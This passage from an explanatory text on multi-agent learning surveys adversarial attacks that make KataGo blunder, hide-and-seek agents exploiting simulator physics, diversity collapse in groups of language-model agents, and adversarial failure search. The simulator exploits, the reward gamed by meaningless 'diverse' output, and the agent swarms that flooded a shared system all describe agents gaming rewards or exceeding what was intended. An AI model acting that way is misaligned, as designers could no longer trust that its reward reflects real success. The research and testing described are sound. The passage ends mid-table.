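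A new adversary would lose almost every game against a superhuman opponent and have few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. They later gave KataGo more search time. Lost games were still useful for training because the adversary's network also learned to predict details such as which player would own each point.

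A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass before it had secured its territory under the computer rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

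When they repeated the attack against the corrected program, they found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

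This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary remained a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it.

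People could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players used the same idea against KataGo and four other programs (ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai). Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, so the general weakness carried over to other programs much better than the adversary's exact moves did.

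### How well the defences worked

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from positions that contained rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again, taking 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

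Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers performed:

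| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
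| Same program | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker was almost harmless at 4,096 visits. But the attacker from the final round, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as the defender, still won often at much higher search levels. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings, but could still be defeated by small changes in their size or contents that people handle easily.

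The vision transformer result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning does little to push a program to explore positions that both misjudge. They did not test this by training an equally strong program in another way, so it remains a hypothesis.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack as an example of a weak player tricking a leading program into serious blunders. It is still unknown whether versions of KataGo released since May 2024 could withstand newly trained attackers.

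### What the Go results mean for teams

In two-player zero-sum games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's weakness shows how far real training can fall short of this ideal. Teams with a shared reward lack even this theoretical guarantee. Two crate robots that have both learned to wait are at an equilibrium, and two pairs that each coordinate perfectly may still fail when they swap partners.

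The adversary's win rates against KataGo don't carry over to teams either, because an adversary deliberately steers the game towards the position that KataGo misjudges, and a teammate normally has no reason to do so. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, so a similar flaw in a team might stay hidden for years in ordinary use. The flaw would become more urgent if a hostile agent could join the team or take control of a member.

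In teams as in Go, excellent average performance is weak evidence of how an agent will handle situations that never arose in training. A teammate can create such a situation without meaning harm, as the person filling the other pot did in Overcooked. In both settings, fixing the known examples may not fix the underlying error.

### Widening the set of opponents

Population methods train agents against many strategies instead of only their latest copies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general version called policy-space response oracles. It begins with one policy per player, usually random play, and repeats four steps:

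1. Simulate games between the policies found so far and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to assign each policy a probability, for example by finding an equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new policy that does as well as possible when the others draw their policies with these probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the population.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters to train against the whole population. An agent that trains only against its latest opponent keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If policy-space response oracles also start with rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the search can stop.

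The table takes much more computation to fill as the number of players grows. If each player has ten policies, there are 100 combinations to simulate for two players and 100,000 for five.

This method can also stop too soon in cooperative tasks. In the crate game, when a robot's partner acts randomly, waiting does better than lifting, so waiting can join the population first. The equilibrium is then for both robots to wait, and the search ends without adding a robot that lifts. A population built from best responses to existing partners can therefore show relative overgeneralisation.

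AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of different kinds of agents. Its main agents had to perform well against the whole league. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the league. An exploiter's job was to create situations from which the main agents could learn, so it didn't have to be a good all-round player. The league also kept frozen copies of earlier agents, so that old weaknesses wouldn't return unnoticed.

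The KataGo adversary exposed weaknesses much as a main exploiter does, but only after KataGo had become superhuman. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues and policy-space response oracles may produce more robust programs than self-play, but require more computation. The nine-round experiment gives an idea of how much more, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

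### Exploits the designers had not foreseen

Competition can also expose errors in the environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiding team earned +1 at each step if all its members were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seeking team earned the opposite. Agents could lock objects in place, but they received no reward for using the objects.

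The agents shared one policy, so this was self-play rather than a league. But the two teams had opposing goals, and each new strategy put the other team in a new situation. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes after that, the hiders were moving the ramps far away and locking them in place.

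Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end there, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

If the researchers had stopped training when the ramp defence appeared, after about 110 million episodes, they would have missed this exploit. They also found agents taking advantage of other inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and hiders running out of the play area behind boxes. Fewer strategies appeared when they made the starting arrangements less varied, so competition alone did not account for the range of strategies.

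Because the teams had opposing goals, the agents had a reason to find and repeat exploits that changed who won. They would have had no such reason to pursue an error that did not affect either team's score. Two crate robots that share a reward have no opponent trying to make their lift fail, so their designers would have to add one or look for failures another way.

### What the partner generator leaves out

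Training with more partners doesn't necessarily expose an agent to more relevant situations. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. Partners trained by self-play for the highest score all make onion soup. An agent trained with these partners using Fictitious Co-Play spoiled the soup of a person who was using tomatoes. Hundreds more partners trained for the same reward would probably have made onion soup too.

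Designers can widen the pool by giving partners different preferences, including some that lower the score. That would cover the person who likes tomatoes if a taste for tomatoes is among those preferences. It might still miss someone who stops to clean the kitchen or leaves halfway through.

Tests often have the same gap as training. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 varied partners and evaluates it with 16 others generated by the same procedure. The test partners are new to the agent, but neither group includes behaviour that the procedure can't produce.

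One way to expose this is to test agents with partners generated by a different procedure from the one used in training. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) used this test in a task that neither partner could complete alone. Agents from Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary population training got worse with the new partners, while agents trained with partners whose perception and movement had human-like limits did not. These human-like partners still varied less than real players, and a study with people is planned but has not yet established whether the advantage holds.

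## How groups of language-model agents narrow their search

Language-model agents usually have not trained together before they start work. Their search depends mainly on the underlying model's tendencies and on which agents read each other's answers. Copies of one model tend to propose similar answers, and if they also settle early on which agents to consult, they may never see a good answer found elsewhere in the group.

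### Settling on a partner too early

Choi and colleagues had language-model agents choose between two peers, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The agents tended to settle on one peer early, even though they saw both peers' records before every question and the prompt warned that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed the same tendency as GPT-5 over 30 runs each. The upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives a bonus to options tried less often, mostly chose the better peer but kept checking the other.

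A few questions aren't enough evidence for such a firm choice. Even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would have the better record about one time in five. Choosing the worse peer loses few correct answers when the peers are this close, but Qwen2.5-7B also gave nearly every question to the worse peer in many runs where one peer was right 10 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. That loses about 20 correct answers for every 50 questions.

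In a follow-up test by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could use upper-confidence-bound scores when it was given them, but it didn't reliably work them out itself. One peer was now right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. In 50 per cent of runs with the ordinary prompt, the agent was still choosing the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. Putting the upper-confidence-bound formula in the prompt reduced this to 23 per cent, and giving the agent scores from an external calculator reduced it to zero.

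### Guiding the choice of partner

Choi and colleagues therefore let an algorithm choose. In their method, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), every agent first answers a question alone. In each later round, the algorithm picks one peer for each agent to read, and the agent revises its answer. The algorithm picks the peer a with the highest score:

score(a) = θ_a · x_a + α √( x_aᵀ A_a⁻¹ x_a )

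The list x_a contains nine numbers that describe how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own and from the rest of the group's, how useful the peer has been, and how far the discussion has progressed. The weights θ_a turn these numbers into a predicted reward. The matrix A_a starts as the identity matrix and grows by x_a x_aᵀ each time the agent consults that peer. If x_a were just the number 1, the bonus after n consultations would be α/√(1 + n), which falls from α at the start to α/10 after 99 consultations. With all nine numbers, the bonus can also be large for a peer the agent has consulted often, if the situation is unfamiliar.

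The reward is half the sum of the revised answer's score and its improvement over the original answer's score. An agent that corrects a wrong answer earns 1, one that keeps a right answer earns 0.5, one that stays wrong earns 0, and one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one earns −0.5. Calculating the reward requires the correct answers, so designers need solved questions before they can use the method on unsolved ones.

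Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of group. In one, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from HotpotQA, a reading test. Each copy had one of ten passages, and only two passages contained the evidence. In the other, GPT-5 and three small models worked on hard maths problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the agents' average accuracy in the last round, while MACE was still learning:

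| How agents got a partner | HotpotQA | Maths | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 31.3% | 64.5% | 54.0% |
| Language model chose | 22.6% | 61.8% | 43.4% |
| Fixed neighbour | 27.0% | 59.9% | 46.0% |
| Random | 27.3% | 56.1% | 47.5% |

On two of the three tasks, the language models' own choices did worse than random choices, even though the models had the same information as MACE. On GPQA, GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. MACE kept its lead on new questions after the researchers froze its weights. It scored 57.6 per cent on GPQA, compared with 46.0 per cent for the models' own choices.

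The comparison with random partners doesn't support Choi and colleagues' claim that even GPT-5 benefits from MACE. During learning on GPQA, GPT-5 finished at 66.7 per cent with MACE and 70.7 per cent with random partners. The difference is four questions out of 99 and may be due to chance, but the average gain clearly came from the three weaker models.

Removing the exploration bonus cut MACE's score on HotpotQA from 31.3 to 21.0 per cent, well below random choice. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule that ignored the content of the answers scored 29.3 per cent, close to the full method.

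### What the regret bounds assume

MACE's expected regret over T choices grows no faster than √T log T, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Choi and colleagues prove this assuming that rewards are exactly a weighted sum of the nine numbers, with fixed weights, plus well-behaved noise. Real peers revise their answers as they read others, so the assumption holds at best approximately.

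The bound is also too loose to be of much use for experiments of this size. In the HotpotQA test, each agent made 1,500 choices while MACE was learning, and it couldn't have lost more than 2,250 units of reward. With the largest noise that such rewards allow, the bound is over 14,000.

Choi and colleagues construct a case to show what happens when a greedy learner doesn't explore. One peer answers correctly 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4. The learner asks each peer once, then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, the better peer gets its first question wrong and the worse one gets its first question right. The learner then never returns to the better peer, because that peer's average stays at 0 and the worse peer's average can fall but never reach 0. Each later question yields, on average, half a correct answer less than asking the better peer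 would, so the expected regret over T questions is at least (T − 1)/32.

This loss grows in proportion to T, so in long enough runs it exceeds MACE's bound by any margin. The proof shows how an early accident can permanently affect a learner that always chooses the option with the higher average. It doesn't establish that GPT-5 follows this rule.

### Measuring the variety of ideas

Choosing a good partner helps only if someone in the group has something useful to offer. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined how a group's organisation affects the range of ideas it produces. They generated more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3. In each session, several agents discussed a topic and then wrote one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each arrangement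 of agents.

Chen and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. A separate model turns each proposal into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that proposals with similar meanings have similar lists. For n proposals, the researchers fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the variation is spread over independent directions. Then

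Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The sum is the entropy formula that designers use in an entropy bonus. For two proposals with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated proposals (s = 0) score 2, and two identical ones (s = 1) score 1. The score is 1.75 at s = 0.5 and 1.22 at s = 0.9. Fifty unrelated proposals would score 50.

Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets without knowing which arrangement had produced them. Their majority judgement of which set was more diverse matched the Vendi score 87 per cent of the time. The score does not measure how good the ideas are, so quality must be measured separately.

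### Which groups produced the widest range

Every agent in the main comparison ran on the same model, and the arrangements differed only in the roles in the prompts and the order of discussion. DeepSeek-V3 itself gave 60 proposals from each arrangement a score out of 10, so the quality scores reflect that model's biases.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
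| Junior researchers with no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader with junior researchers | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The interdisciplinary experts' proposals were rated the most novel individually but varied the least as a set. On neuroscience, for example, their titles kept combining multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while the junior groups' titles ranged over memory replay, attention, the timing of neural signals and alternatives to the standard training algorithm. A designer who read one proposal from each group might well prefer the experts' and would have to read many to find out that the experts had explored a smaller area.

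The 0.6-point gain in quality may be worth the lost variety for somebody who needs one proposal to act on, though the junior groups' proposals looked more workable. Variety matters more when people will test many proposals and keep the best.

Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing largely to authority. In the groups with a leader, about 61 per cent of sessions contained replies that opened by agreeing with or building on an earlier speaker, and fewer than 1 per cent contained replies that opened by disagreeing. But those groups had the second-highest Vendi score, which measures diversity, so the explanation doesn't fit well. Senior agents talking as equals also produced more varied proposals than junior ones.

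Agents working under a leader also wrote less, about 337 words per session between them, compared with 1,203 in the junior groups. Some of the difference in variety may therefore come from the length of the discussion rather than from deference. The safest conclusion is that roles and turn-taking can change a group's range considerably, but a job title in a prompt doesn't predict whether the range will widen or narrow.

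### Larger groups and longer discussions

Adding agents increased diversity only slightly. When Chen and colleagues increased the group from three agents to seven, the average Vendi score (a measure of diversity) within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

That fall is less dramatic than it sounds. Each group wrote one proposal per session whatever its size, and the score always compared 50 proposals, so the ratio would have dropped to 3.09/7, or 0.44, even if the extra agents had changed nothing. Adding four agents increased variety by only about 7 per cent, but that isn't evidence that the larger groups had fewer ideas.

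Within a single session, by contrast, the agents settled on a general direction as the rounds went on, but the ideas they discussed spread further apart around it. A discussion can therefore seem increasingly wide-ranging to anyone following it, even though 50 such discussions end up with much the same ideas. Detecting this kind of blind spot requires comparing separate runs.

### When models talk only to each other

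In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave the agents no task. For each of five models, three copies talked to each other for 1,000 rounds, in three separate runs, with no topic, roles or outside information. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped changing. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten.

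Discussions among people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved 0.14 further. Kong and colleagues also measured variety with the Vendi score, divided by the number of pieces of text so that its maximum is 1. The human discussions scored 0.31 higher than the models', while the models' score fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds. These two figures come from calculations that split the text differently, but they suggest that the models began with a narrow range and lost comparatively little of it by talking.

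The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the prompts and the memory, varied the number of agents from one to ten, mixed models from different developers, and injected random disturbances. None of these reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. They also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Going from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

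A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in a similar way, so this can happen without interaction between agents. Chen and colleagues, however, argue that diversity collapse comes mainly from how agents interact. The two findings are compatible if a model's own tendencies limit diversity to a narrow range and the group's structure determines where in that range it falls.

Kong and colleagues suspect that feedback through the text causes the narrowing. In one small model, Llama 3-8B, they found that components that look up earlier sequences and make the model more likely to repeat them became more active as the conversation went on. They call this a candidate mechanism because the evidence comes from one model and doesn't establish that these components cause the narrowing.

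The study had only three runs per condition and corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, so it could have missed modest improvements. A conversation with no purpose is also a severe test. Agents that run code or read documents keep receiving information they didn't write, which gives them a reason to change direction.

### Two ways of searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments, published in August, in which 45 agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents all had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They could choose where to look, share findings on a forum and review each other's reports. A separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone on parts of the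 code that the researchers assigned to them.

The coordinating swarm found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token, or piece of text, as the pre-assigned agents. It found 266 in 27 million tokens, about 9.9 per million, while the pre-assigned agents found 21 in 6.5 million, about 3.2 per million. The totals differ by a factor of about thirteen because the swarm also processed about four times as many tokens.

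The methods also differed in scope. The pre-assigned agents had instructions to concentrate on each project's core directories, and about half of the swarm's finds were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. The experiment can't rank the methods, because nobody knows what the pre-assigned agents would have found with four times the budget and the freedom to look anywhere. It also doesn't isolate the forum's contribution, which would require testing 45 agents with the swarm's budget and freedom but no way to communicate.

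The swarm missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the pre-assigned agents found, despite its larger budget. Both searches found the other 12, and an overlap like this can help estimate how many faults both missed. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so communication doesn't always make agents do the same thing. The agents could see on the forum what others had already found, and they earned nothing for a duplicate report.

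### The same model making the same choice

In Anthropic's other experiments, agents often made identical choices without any pressure to agree. Thirty copies of one model started at the same time to build a game, and 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

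Agents choosing the same story title is harmless, but when the shared choice is a bad one, it becomes a correlated failure, which is the same error made by many agents at once because they share a model, training or context. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system by checking for openings up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. One agent checking this often might have gained an advantage, but because they all did it, very few jobs got through.

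A test with a single agent can miss such a failure, because the habit does damage only when many copies share it. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, with different instructions, histories and underlying models. The experiments show what happens when those differences are small, which is likely when one company runs many copies of the same system.

### When the decisive facts stay private

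Groups can also overlook information that one of their members already has. In a hidden profile, the facts that all members know favour the wrong option, and only one member knows each of the decisive facts. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. If the points carry equal weight, B is the better choice, with four points to three. But each agent initially knows three points for A and only one for B, so all four initially prefer A.

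To choose correctly, the agents have to share their private facts and give one another's facts enough weight to overturn an apparent agreement. Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind for each model, in which groups of four agents discussed a decision on a matter such as hiring, investments or property and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models.

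A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence. Most groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. Their votes followed the shared facts, which were chosen to point to the wrong answer. Because the test was constructed this way, its percentages don't show how often shared facts are misleading in real decisions.

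Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more is a risky remedy, because the dissenter may be lying. In another experiment, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have spotted the lies by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Anthropic points out that more trust would help with hidden profiles but hurt in this experiment, and more scepticism would do the reverse. An agent needs to judge each source by its record, which takes the kind of deliberate checking that Choi and colleagues found missing.

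### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's range?

Developers often use reinforcement learning after a model's initial training to make it follow instructions or solve problems with checkable answers. The model then favours responses that earned a high reward, so it can become both more accurate and less exploratory.

Suppose a model solves problem A on 50 per cent of its attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. Training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent but reduces its success rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 26 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 93 to 50 per cent, because the original model had an 87 per cent chance of solving B. The fall would be the same if 100 copies of the model each tried each problem once.

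In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer, on a wider range of tasks, and took measures to keep it from settling too early. Their trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Whether training narrows a model's search therefore seems to depend on how developers train it.

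The evidence on open-ended ideas is less direct. Chen and colleagues found that more strongly aligned models (those trained more to behave as people want) produced a narrower range of proposals with little gain in quality. However, they compared finished models from different developers, which also differ in size and data. Kong and colleagues tested two models that hobbyists had retrained to refuse fewer requests, and the conversations still narrowed. Safety training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but retraining a model to refuse less doesn't undo all the effects of earlier reinforcement learning.

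Rewarding variety directly can fail in another way. Kong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model for diverse output. Separate runs became more different from one another, but the transcripts showed that each was repeating its own kind of nonsense. Measured diversity rose even though the output was meaningless, much as the agents that stepped back and forth over a waypoint collected reward without reaching their goals.

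### Comparing the remedies

Writing first drafts independently is an old remedy for narrow search. Psychologists found that people in brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same number working alone, partly because people can't think freely while listening. In the nominal group technique, members write down their ideas before anyone speaks. When Chen and colleagues had agents do this, discussions started with much more variety than ordinary discussions did. But the 18 matching branch names show that independent drafts can still be very similar when every agent has the same model and instructions. Drafting separately prevents agents from copying each other, but it can't supply ideas that the model seldom produces.

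Groups that communicate sparsely keep exploring different solutions for longer. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of people solving a complex problem. The simulated people copied better solutions from their contacts or tried small changes to their own. Densely connected groups did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but sparsely connected groups kept more variety and did better in the end.

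Chen and colleagues found something similar when they split agents into small subgroups and reshuffled them every round. Variety recovered partway through the discussion, and the agents kept criticising each other's ideas for longer. With the reasoning model o1-mini, however, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although that comparison also changed the agents' roles. Sparse communication is a disadvantage in a hidden profile, where the decisive facts must reach everyone before the vote. Agents could work apart while generating options and then come together to decide, but none of these experiments measured the two stages together.

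The evidence for mixing different models in a group is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Mixing didn't reliably widen the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied. Chen and colleagues found that group structures ranked in the same order when groups combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as when they used one model, so mixing didn't cancel the effect of structure. Different models may still make different mistakes on tasks with right answers, and a measure of variety in meaning wouldn't detect that difference.

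Guided exploration has the clearest measured benefit, but it improves the choice among existing answers and does not widen the range of new ones. It beat the models' own choices by 10.6 percentage points on GPQA when the agents differed greatly in ability, by 2 points with four stronger and more evenly matched models, and by 0.9 points with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B working on maths problems.

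## Searching for failures with adversaries and diverse tests

Designers can also search for the conditions in which a trained team fails. The simplest approach is to run the team on randomly chosen ordinary tasks and record any failures. This measures average performance well but is a poor way to find rare disasters.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that testers need at least N runs to be reasonably confident that a system fails less than once in N. If one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of safe driving, a manufacturer has to test a car for at least 100 million miles to know whether to sell it. Even then, a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of finishing the test without a crash.

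The problem also arose in their own simulations. A humanoid robot that had practised standing for just under 300,000 episodes typically fell once in 110,000. Random testing would have needed more episodes than the training to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall. They also compared 50 versions of the robot from different stages of training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 versions still had no recorded falls, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them.

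### Learning where failures are likely

Uesato and colleagues instead built an adversary, a program that chooses tests in order to make the agent fail. Let x be the starting conditions of a run, such as the robot's initial posture, and let f(x) be the estimated probability that the agent fails from there. The search has four steps:

1. Record the starting conditions and outcomes of runs during training.
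2. Train a neural network on these records to predict f(x).
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, and run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. Repeat the third step until the agent fails.

This saves time because a prediction takes far less computation than a run. The table gives median results for five agents on each task. The driving agent failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell.

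| Task | Runs to a failure, random tests | Runs to a failure, guided tests | Time, random tests | Time, guided tests and network training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues report that their method reduced the number of runs needed by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. It reduced the time needed by smaller factors, 27 and 61, because the network takes a while to train.

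Simply repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training typically found a fall after about 10,000 runs. It found no falls for one of the five humanoids, because that agent had learned to handle those starting postures but could still fall from others.

Guided tests use difficult conditions on purpose, so the share that fail is not the agent's ordinary failure rate. To estimate that rate, testers have to give less weight to conditions that were tested more often than they ordinarily occur.

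### Why the search learns from weaker agents

The finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples for the network. Collecting 100 falls would have taken about 11 million runs. Earlier versions fell much more often, and records of their runs already existed. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the network on those records and included as an input how far the humanoid's training had progressed at the time of each run.

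They explain why this can work with a simplified model:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here θ identifies the version of the agent, g(x) is the difficulty of the starting conditions, and h(θ) is that version's tendency to fail. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples for learning g. The network's estimate of h for the final version may be wrong, but that error multiplies every prediction for that version by the same factor, so it doesn't change which test has the highest predicted risk.

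The method tests the wrong situations when the final agent fails for a new reason. Suppose early versions of the crate robots slip on wet floors. By the end of training, they slow down on wet floors, but they have also learned to swing the crate to save time, which causes failures under low shelves. The early versions never swung the crate, so their failures contain no evidence that low shelves are dangerous, and the network keeps selecting wet floors for tests.

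Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though the early failures were a good guide in both of their tasks. For estimating failure rates, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst requires twice as much testing as random tests alone. The KataGo adversary reduced this risk by training against progressively stronger versions of its opponent.

### Many copies of one fault

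If the predictor were perfect, the quickest way to find a failure would be to test the most dangerous starting condition repeatedly. That is enough to prove that an agent can fail, but designers usually want to know all the ways it can fail.

Suppose the crate robots fail 30 per cent of the time when the load is 20 centimetres off centre, and 10 per cent of the time when a person walks between them. A search for the highest failure probability will return loads that are 19, 20 and 21 centimetres off centre, and may never find the failures that involve a person. Designers could repair the first fault and search again, but each repair takes time and may introduce another fault.

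Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that testers should look for varied faults rather than as many as possible. This requires a descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how the agent behaved in a run. Two crashes with similar descriptors are probably more alike than two with very different ones.

Novelty search uses only the descriptor and ignores how well the agent did. It scores a run by its average distance from the most similar earlier runs, and makes new tests by modifying those that produced unusual behaviour. If earlier runs ended 1, 2 and 3 metres from a door, a run that ends 10 metres away scores 8, and one that ends 2.5 metres away scores 0.83. This can help when each test gives only a pass or a fail, because the search doesn't need a measure of how close a passing run came to failure.

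### How MAP-Elites works

Quality-diversity search also takes the severity of each result into account. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible descriptors into cells and keeps the highest-scoring test found for each cell. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, describes how it fills this collection, called an archive:

1. Run some random tests and store each one in the cell that matches its descriptor.
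2. Pick a stored test at random and add small random changes to its settings. This is the mutation step.
3. Run the new test and work out its score and descriptor.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the new test. If the cell already holds one, replace it only if the new test scores higher.
5. Go back to the second step.

For the crate robots, let the score be the largest angle to which the crate tilts, with the crate tipping over at 30 degrees. The descriptor records where the largest tilt happened (pickup or doorway) and whether the robots lifted within half a second of each other (together or apart). This gives four cells. The table follows five made-up tests:

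| Test | Floor slope | Load off centre | Camera delay | Largest tilt | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
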